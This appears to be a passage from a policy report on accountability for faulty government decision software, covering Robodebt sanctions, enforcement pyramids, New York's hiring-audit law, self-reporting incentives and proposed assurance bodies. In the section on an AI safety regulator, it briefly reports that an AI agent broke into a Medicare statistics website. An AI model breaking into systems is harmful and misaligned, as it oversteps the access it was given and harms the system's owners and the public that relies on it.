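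Compensation has an advantage over a fine because it goes to the victims and grows with their number. But most of this money came years after the debts, and taxpayers paid for it. Compensation would influence officials more if it appeared in the responsible department's accounts and the department's head had to explain it to parliament.

Officials faced two separate processes. In one, the Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees standards in the national civil service, announced in September 2024 that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct 97 times in total. The 12 included two former heads of the Department of Human Services. The penalties for those still in the service included demotions and fines, but the commission could not punish anyone who had left.

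The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). The NACC at first declined to investigate, saying that it could not impose sanctions and that the Royal Commission had already fully explored the six people's conduct, as Curtis reports in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats*. After its independent inspector criticised how it had handled a conflict of interest, the NACC had the decision reconsidered, and an investigation began in April 2025.

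The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, published in March 2026, reports that the commission heard from more than 40 witnesses and found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had misled another department in 2015, and Serena Wilson had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Kate Chaney's *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026) identifies Withnell as a former general manager at the Department of Human Services and Wilson as a former deputy secretary of the Department of Social Services. The NACC found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including former prime minister Scott Morrison, who was minister for social services when the scheme began.

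The NACC did not refer either official for prosecution, because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Prosecutors cannot use key admissions that people made during the investigation. An inquiry that can force witnesses to answer will often learn more than the police would, but it may make a conviction harder. When software is faulty, finding out quickly what happened is probably worth that risk. Investigators can reduce the risk by securing emails and system logs before they question anyone.

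The scheme took $11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account without warning, and her reaction gave Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) its title. *The case for abolishing the NACC*, by the economist Quiggin (2026), argues that the commission has little or no capacity to act against senior officials and politicians, and should be abolished or completely restructured. A public finding of corruption is still a serious penalty for someone whose career depended on trust. But these findings came 11 and nine years after the conduct, so they are a weaker warning to officials today.

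Disciplining individual officials is more appropriate when they lied or hid legal advice than when they made honest mistakes. The unlawful jobseeker penalties came from a misunderstanding between two teams, and no single official was clearly to blame. A government could make responsibility clearer by naming one senior official for each system and requiring that official to confirm every year that the software still followed the law.

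### Raising the penalty in steps

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) proposes a general rule for when to punish. A regulator begins with persuasion. If that fails, it moves to a warning, then a civil penalty, then prosecution, and finally it suspends or revokes the offender's licence. The book draws these steps as a pyramid because most cases should end with persuasion, at the wide base.

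The argument draws on game theory. Punishing a firm that is willing to comply wastes money and causes resentment, while going easy on a cheat invites more cheating. A regulator that will deal with the same firm many times can do better by cooperating when the firm cooperates and punishing it when it evades the rules. Even if the regulator rarely uses the severe penalties at the top, they give firms a reason to cooperate earlier.

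Agencies suit the lower steps well. They deal with the same regulators for decades, and many of their staff care about public service and reputation. The difficulty is at the top, because nobody can close the pension office. The upper steps therefore need substitutes:

| Step | For a company | Possible equivalent for an agency |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Advice and a deadline | The same |
| Warning | Warning letter | Published reprimand, with a reply from the agency's head |
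| Civil penalty | Fine | Extra compensation for victims, and loss of the expected savings |
| Severe penalty | Prosecution | Court action, and discipline for officials who lied or disobeyed |
| Last resort | Loss of licence | Loss of permission to automate harmful decisions |

A regulator also has to be willing to escalate its sanctions, and the ICO's dealings with London's Metropolitan Police are a recent test of this. The ICO's *Metropolitan Police Service* (2026) records that the force obeyed a May 2024 enforcement notice over freedom-of-information requests but received another in March 2026 because its performance was still unacceptable. In August the ICO issued a notice and a reprimand over data protection. One of the breaches revealed a victim's new address to her alleged stalker, according to Police Professional's *ICO orders MPS to improve data protection after serious disclosure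 breaches* (2026). Muncaster's *ICO Reprimands Met Over Third-Party Data Leak* (2026) reports a further notice and reprimand in October.

Ayres and Braithwaite's approach seems to call for a stronger response by then. In the regulator's defence, the breaches were of different kinds, and British freedom-of-information law does not let it impose fines. But an agency that receives the same response each time has little reason to expect a harsher one.

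The enforcement pyramid needs two changes for software that can stop people's income. Protection for those people should start at once, whatever step the regulator has reached, because they can't wait while it tries to persuade the agency. The regulator should also start near the top of the pyramid when an agency deliberately deceives an assessor, since persuasion depends on honest answers.

Ayres and Braithwaite also want public-interest groups to have the same information and the same right to take legal action as the regulator. This seems especially useful when the regulator and the offender are both part of the state. A welfare-rights group could then go to court if the regulator kept sending letters instead of taking legal action.

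### New York's audit law

New York City's law on hiring software, Local Law 144, shows how little an audit requirement can achieve without enforcement. As Cen and Alur explain, it took effect in 2023 and requires employers to publish information about each tool's yearly bias audit and notify candidates. The law covers employers' decisions about job applicants and staff, not official decisions about benefits or visas, so it is only indirect evidence for government.

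For their 2024 study, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 required notices. The researchers call this "null compliance", because a missing report does not prove that an employer broke the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) also cites this discretion as a reason for the law's limited effect.

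New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, later examined the city department that enforces the law. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) says the state's auditors found 17 possible cases that the department had missed. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints. The department struggled most when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a repost of the comptroller's announcement by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), so employers who hid their tools were the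 least likely to be caught.

The penalties can be substantial. An employer can owe up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts separately. If an audit costs $20,000 and an employer uses a tool without one for 250 working days, the maximum penalty is $500 + (249 × $1,500) = $374,000. Skipping the audit then saves money only if the chance of paying that penalty is below about 5 per cent. Raising the maximum would do little to deter employers who think they have almost no chance of getting caught.

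The city has a similar weakness in overseeing its own agencies. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports on another state audit, which noted that the city relied on its agencies to report which AI tools they used. The city's technology office replied that its annual report in March had listed a record number of tools. That is progress, but it doesn't show how many tools agencies failed to report.

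### Whether harsh sanctions make agencies hide faults

A regulator can encourage agencies to report their own faults by reducing the sanction for those that do. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) shows how this answers the common objection that tough sanctions give agencies a reason to keep quiet. Suppose an agency finds a fault in its software that outsiders have a 20 per cent chance of discovering, and the sanction is $5 million. Keeping quiet has an expected cost of 0.2 × $5 million = $1 million, so the agency has no financial reason to confess if it would still have to pay the full $5 million. If the regulator charges only $800,000 to an agency that comes forward, confessing saves it an expected $200,000.

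In the model, the lack of a discount for self-reporting is a bigger problem than the severity of the sanction. Without a discount, even a mild penalty gives an agency a reason to stay silent. Random audits also help, because they raise the chance of discovery and so the expected penalty for staying silent.

The American environmental regulator can waive the punitive part of a fine if a company finds the violation through its own systematic checks, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, normally within 60 days. The regulator can still take back any profit from the violation. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) found that industrial plants were more likely to report their own violations after recent inspections or other enforcement. This is evidence against the idea that lenient regulators always receive more reports, although agencies may respond differently from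 private plants. The EU AI Act also requires authorities to consider whether an offender reported its own breach, cooperated and reduced the harm.

In Robodebt, officials concealed the legal problem even though no regulator was threatening a large fine. They had other reasons to keep quiet, such as protecting a savings measure and avoiding embarrassment, and those reasons would remain if sanctions were removed.

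A lighter sanction for an agency that reports its own fault may also mean little to the official who found it and fears that reporting it will harm their chances of promotion. The law should therefore protect staff who report promptly, and reserve personal penalties for those who conceal a fault or punish a colleague for raising it. An agency that reports early, stops the harm and preserves its records could avoid every sanction except a public record of the fault. It would still have to compensate the people harmed in full, because their losses are the same whether or not the agency reported the fault.

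The reporting deadline should run from the first credible warning. In the jobseeker penalties case, about six months passed between the outside lawyers' first warning and their draft advice. If the deadline had run from the draft, the employment department could have kept cancelling payments throughout that time and still have reported on time.

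## Proposals for a government-wide assurance body

In most countries, the powers to audit agencies' software, order fixes and punish concealment are split among ombudsmen, auditors, regulators and courts, or do not exist. Recent proposals in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States would fill some of these gaps. They differ on which systems to cover, who checks them, what the checker may see, whether its orders are binding, what penalties apply and who pays.

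### Australia's unfinished framework

The Royal Commission into Robodebt made two recommendations about automation in July 2023. Recommendation 17.1 asked the government to consider legislating for "a consistent legal framework in which automation in government services can operate" (quoted in Kate Chaney MP's *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat*, 2026). Recommendation 17.2 asked it to consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, to monitor and audit automated decision-making (ADM). The government accepted both recommendations, but this committed it only to considering the framework and the body.

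The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025, receiving 41 submissions and holding eight roundtables, according to its *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). Participants wanted agencies to tell people about automation, explain decisions, check systems before launch and keep auditing them afterwards. Of the 20 people who answered the accompanying survey, 18 rated the right to ask for a review as very important and none wanted looser rules for software than for officials, but 20 responses are too few to reveal much about public opinion. The department's summary does not discuss who should do the auditing.

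In March 2026 the Australian Government (2026) told a Senate committee that the department was still developing the framework. It will be technology-neutral, so it should cover a debt formula as well as a learned model, and it will include safeguards and transparency requirements. The government presented this work as its response to both recommendations but did not mention an auditing body when describing the framework. In July ministers listed the framework among five priorities in the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* and put the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, in charge of it, but they announced no deadline.

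Meanwhile, the government has been moving to allow more automation. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* describes a 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for disabled people's support. The bill lets computers make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising a discretion. A clause like this could let a program exercise the kind of discretion that nobody exercised in the jobseeker cancellations. Edward Santow, the former Human Rights Commissioner, objects that automated NDIS decisions will be harder for people to challenge. A general framework might not help them, because parliament can write exceptions into a later Act.

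### What Chaney's bill would let the Ombudsman do

Kate Chaney MP introduced a bill on 7 September 2026, based on her policy paper from that March. It would set one standard for the whole national government, according to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a machine-written summary on a site that tracks Australian parliaments, lists the main duties. Agencies would have to assess the risks before automating a significant decision, tell people when software affected them, and give a meaningful explanation. Officials would need to be able to override high-risk systems. The bill would also prohibit unlawful automation and, with some exceptions, the automation of discretionary judgements.

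The Commonwealth Ombudsman would oversee a public register of systems and gain what OPAX calls "review and audit functions". These would let the Ombudsman look for faults before anyone complained, but a function, unlike a power, does not allow an office to compel others. The summary lists no penalties and no power to order changes to a system. The Ombudsman could therefore still make an agency hand over records and answer questions, but could not make it repair a system, suspend it or compensate anyone, and the agency could reject the audit findings.

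The prohibitions might do more than the audits to change agencies' behaviour. If an Act bans automating discretionary decisions, a person whose payment is stopped by a program can ask a court to set the decision aside. Such a ban would probably have covered the jobseeker cancellations from April 2022. But both agencies thought those cancellations were lawful, so someone outside them would still have had to notice the problem.

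Chaney wrote in March that the overseer must have adequate resources, but under Australia's constitution parliament can pass a spending measure only if the government has recommended it. A private member's bill could therefore give the Ombudsman an audit function without funding the staff to carry it out. Audits would then compete with complaints for the same investigators.

Chaney also argues that Robodebt went unnoticed because it lacked proper independent oversight. This is only partly right, because the Ombudsman did investigate in 2017, but the investigation failed. The office's recent reports on jobseekers and aged care are far more probing, which suggests it could provide that oversight today, though it would need more technical skill to test results as well as procedures.

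The bill has little chance of passing. According to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026), the government has a majority in the lower house and is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own safeguards. A spokesperson for Rowland said in September that consultation was continuing so that the framework would be "appropriate, effective, and durable". Patricia Sparrow, who heads a national organisation for older people, objected in The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) that the government is using these systems now and promising to work out the rules later.

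### A regulator for AI companies

The Australian government has moved much faster to regulate AI companies. In June 2026 an AI agent developed by OpenAI broke into a Medicare statistics website, and the company did not tell the government until September. On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced an AI safety regulator with power to enforce mandatory standards. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the standards will require companies developing the most advanced ("frontier") AI models to have security controls, manage serious risks and report incidents quickly.

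The AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, will assess the models. In March the Australian Government said the institute would not be a regulator, and the new plan keeps assessment separate from regulation. The institute has a budget of $29.8 million over its first four years and $7.9 million a year from 2029–30. Companies will face "significant penalties" if they breach the standards, refuse independent checks or report incidents late, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government has also accepted a recommendation to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches.

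None of this covers the systems that have done the most documented harm to Australians who rely on public services. Government agencies ran the Robodebt formula, the jobseeker software and the aged-care tool, all of which were made of written rules. If a department built a benefits adviser on a frontier model, the institute might check the model's security while nobody outside the department checked whether the adviser gave claimants the right answer. The plan contains most of what a regime for agencies lacks, including compulsory access, independent testing, a duty to report faults and penalties for hiding them. Ministers evidently think such powers are workable against companies. Some would transfer easily to departments, although a financial penalty would raise the usual problem of one part of government paying another.

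### Britain's committee report and the bill that lapsed

The most ambitious proposal is in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026 by the British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. It calls for an AI Bill and a new regulator covering businesses and public authorities. The committee found that many British regulators deal with parts of AI but nobody coordinates them, which leaves some people without any remedy. Its examples include software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people.

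Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, describes how the law would work. It would sort systems by risk, and those most dangerous to human rights would need approval before being supplied or used. Everyone in the supply chain would have a duty to look for risks, in proportion to their role. Organisations would have to disclose any use of AI that significantly affects people and explain its purpose. The regulator could remove a system from use. Alex Sobel, chair of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, says in the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that the regulator would need "the teeth to ensure enforcement".

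The committee also wants to move responsibility from the organisations that use AI towards the companies that develop it, which can now use contracts to pass liability on to those users. This would help a small council that buys a product it cannot inspect. It would help less in a case like Robodebt, where the agency had asked for the faulty feature. A department that helps specify its own software would need to take on a developer's duties as well as a user's.

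The proposal's scope is both too narrow and too broad. The committee describes AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act", so the law would probably not cover a fixed benefits formula. Yet the proposal would also ban the development of very powerful AI that might escape human control. A regulator responsible for superintelligence, deepfakes, workplace monitoring and a council's housing software could easily neglect the housing software, since it attracts the least attention. A separate public-sector division with its own budget would reduce that risk.

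The government had two months to reply, until 14 November. In July 2024 it had promised legislation on the most powerful AI models, but it had not introduced a bill by the time the committee reported. The promise concerned the companies developing those models, not departments' own use of software.

An earlier bill, introduced in September 2024 by the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, dealt only with the public sector. Its long title, on the UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]* page, refers to "automated and algorithmic tools", which is broad enough to include rules-based software. The bill would have required public authorities to complete impact assessments and follow transparency standards. It passed its third reading in the House of Lords on 7 February 2025, according to Westminster Brief's *Public Authority Algorithmic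 and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]*, but never had a first reading in the Commons, and it lapsed when the session ended in 2026. Private members' bills usually need the government to make time for them, so its failure is little evidence of its merits, but it does suggest that the government did not consider the subject urgent.

### Audits that earn a court's trust in the United States

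*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes using the American courts instead of a new regulator. It argues that government has become too complicated for courts, Congress and the public to follow, and that adding procedure, the usual remedy, has made the problem worse. For example, the environmental regulator took three years to change one number in its standard for fine particles in the air, during which it processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page explanation.

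Caputo proposes three changes to the law. An agency that uses AI in a decision would have to keep a dossier recording the system's purpose, versions, test results and monitoring. If an update in effect changed the rule the system applies, the agency would have to follow the procedure for changing a rule. A court reviewing the decision would check whether the agency had audited the system against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, and would defer to the agency if it had.

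Suppose an agency retrains the model it uses to screen disability claims, and claims based on back pain, which usually passed before, now mostly fail. Under the second change, the agency might have to announce this and invite comments, as it would if it had rewritten its manual. Under the third, a rejected claimant's lawyer could point out that no one had audited the new version, and the judge would review the decision more sceptically. One good audit could support thousands of decisions, so the cost of oversight would rise more slowly than the number of claims.

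Unlike a fine, this gives an agency a reason to test its software without taking money from its budget. An audit should not protect a program that misreads a statute, because since 2024 American courts have no longer had to defer to agencies' interpretations of the law. The weakness is that a judge sees a system only when somebody sues, so an agency whose clients are too poor to go to court would have little to gain from an audit. Those clients are often the people whom mistakes hurt most.

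The scheme's value would also depend on who did the audits. An audit unit inside the agency would know the system best, but it would report to the managers who wanted the system. Inspectors general, the watchdogs placed inside federal agencies, are more independent and already have a right to the agency's records. But they can only recommend changes, and the president can dismiss them, as Donald Trump did with more than a dozen in January 2025. A central review office in the White House could apply one standard to every agency and delay a bad system, but it would answer to the same president who has ordered agencies to adopt AI faster.

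Congress would find it hard to protect the head of such an office from dismissal by the president. In June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned the 1935 precedent that let Congress give the heads of expert agencies that protection, as Caputo recounts. An auditor who answers to Congress, like the head of the Government Accountability Office, is safer. But the court ruled in 1986 that Congress cannot give executive power to an official whom it can remove, so such an auditor could examine a system but probably could not switch it off. The United States may therefore have to put the auditor under Congress and leave binding orders to the courts.

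### One new body or stronger existing ones

The Attorney-General's framework in Australia is not yet detailed enough to compare with the other live proposals, which differ most in scope and in what happens after a bad result:

| Proposal | Systems covered | Who would check | What the checker could see | Consequence of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaney's bill | Significant automated decisions by national agencies | The agency, then the Ombudsman | The public register, and any records the Ombudsman demands | Recommendations under existing law, or a court case |
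| Australian AI safety regulator | Frontier models from AI companies | The AI Safety Institute | The models | Financial penalties for the company |
| UK committee's regulator | AI in business and government | The new regulator | What developers and users must disclose | Withdrawal of the system, and other sanctions |
| Caputo's reforms | AI used in US federal decisions | An auditor, then a court | The system's dossier | Less deference from the court |

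None of the arrangements in the table both covers rules-based government software and lets a regulator issue binding orders. The first covers this software but carries weak consequences. The second and third carry stronger consequences but would probably miss a program like Robodebt. Parliament could close this gap by creating a new body or giving an existing one more powers.

A single body makes it easier to build expertise. A small regulator that examines one system every two years cannot keep a lawyer, a programmer and a statistician busy, whereas staff at a central body would see dozens of systems and learn which faults recur. Information Age reported that, after the November announcement, Prins Ralston, the head of the Australian Computer Society, asked about the people who would do the testing: "Where are those people in the plan?" Five regulators recruiting separately would make the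 shortage of assessors worse.

A central body could also hold every agency to common tests, perhaps with some variation between agencies. Of the 20 people who answered the Australian department's survey, 11 thought agencies should be able to adapt the rules to their needs and seven wanted the same rules for all.

The main argument against a new body is that it would lack close knowledge of the services it checked. A programmer can confirm that the aged-care tool follows its rules, but a clinician is needed to recognise that the result would leave someone with motor neurone disease without enough help. The Dutch inspectors who found the errors in the probation tool already knew that service. A central body could borrow such people for each review, provided they came from outside the agency being checked.

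Duplication is easier to manage. An Australian who disputes a home-care decision can already go to a tribunal or the Ombudsman, and another office would add to the confusion if it also took complaints. The new office should therefore audit systems and leave individual cases to the existing bodies. Those bodies would have to pass on complaints that suggested a program was faulty. The law would also need to name one of them to take the lead when an audit also found a breach of privacy or discrimination law.

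The cost of such reviews seems modest for a national government. Deloitte's review of the jobseeker software cost $440,000 before the partial refund. Twenty reviews a year at that price would cost $8.8 million, a little more than the AI Safety Institute's planned long-term budget of $7.9 million. Preventing one failure that led to a settlement as large as the second Robodebt settlement, $475 million, would cover about 54 years of reviews. This does not prove that the reviews would be worth the money, because some would find nothing and agencies would have to pay for any repairs.

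Strengthening an existing body would be much faster than creating a new one. The Ombudsman and the national audit office already have premises, legal powers to obtain records and a relationship with parliament. A new authority might spend two or three years recruiting and writing its rules while agencies launched more systems. But the Ombudsman would face a conflict of interest that a new body would not. If the office audited and passed a system, and people then complained about the result, it would have to review its own audit.

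The audit office seems the better place for audits in Australia, since it does not handle individual complaints. The Ombudsman could keep that work and send it evidence of recurring faults. Neither office should decide whether to suspend a system based only on its own findings. Parliament could give that power to a small separate panel with lawyers and technical members, subject to a quick appeal to a court. This arrangement would satisfy recommendation 17.2 without a large new institution. Parliament could make the audit unit independent later if it outgrew the audit office.

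### The case for growth and faster services

Some governments would put their effort into expanding the use of AI rather than into a new assurance body. In July 2024 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said the government was putting AI "at the heart" of its agenda for growth and better public services, Computer Weekly reports. The Australian government describes its planned framework as an "enabling environment" for automation. On this view, most people suffer more from slow services than from faulty software, and a new overseer would delay good and bad systems alike.

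The argument deserves weight because waiting harms people. Suppose 10,000 people a month apply for a benefit and wait 30 days for an official to decide. Software could approve the straightforward 70 per cent in a day. If an outside check delays the software's launch by four months, 28,000 people each wait 29 days longer than necessary. An overseer that counted only the errors it prevented would miss these delays. Caputo's account of American rule-making suggests that safeguards that each seem reasonable can together nearly halt an agency's work.

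Supporters of oversight mostly agree that automation is useful. According to The Medical Republic, Chaney told parliament that it can handle routine decisions faster and more consistently and free officials for difficult cases. She responds to the growth argument by saying that people will resist automation they do not trust. More than 80 per cent of the 761 people who answered her local survey were uncomfortable with government using automated systems to help make decisions, and nearly 80 per cent supported independent oversight. The survey covered people in one electorate who chose to respond, and Chaney does not show that oversight would make them more comfortable.

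The Australian cases provide better evidence. Part of the employment department's penalty system has been switched off since 2024, and the aged-care tool is under review after its launch. Both departments would probably have saved time by finding the faults first. Bad automation has slowed these services, so a government that wants faster services has its own reasons to pay for checks on the riskiest systems.

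The Open Rights Group, a British campaign group, doubts that the public is the main beneficiary of rapid AI adoption. Its statement *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* (2026), backed by members of three parties, says that economic performance and innovation seem to be the principal motives. But a faster benefit payment helps the claimant, and a wrong one harms them, whatever the minister's motive.

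A government can design an overseer to protect speed as well as accuracy. The overseer could publish how long its reviews take and how many people are waiting for the systems under review. In the benefit example, the agency could let the software approve straightforward claims during the four months and send the rest to an official. Nearly all of the 28,000 people would then get their money on time, and nobody would lose a benefit because of a program that no outsider had tested.
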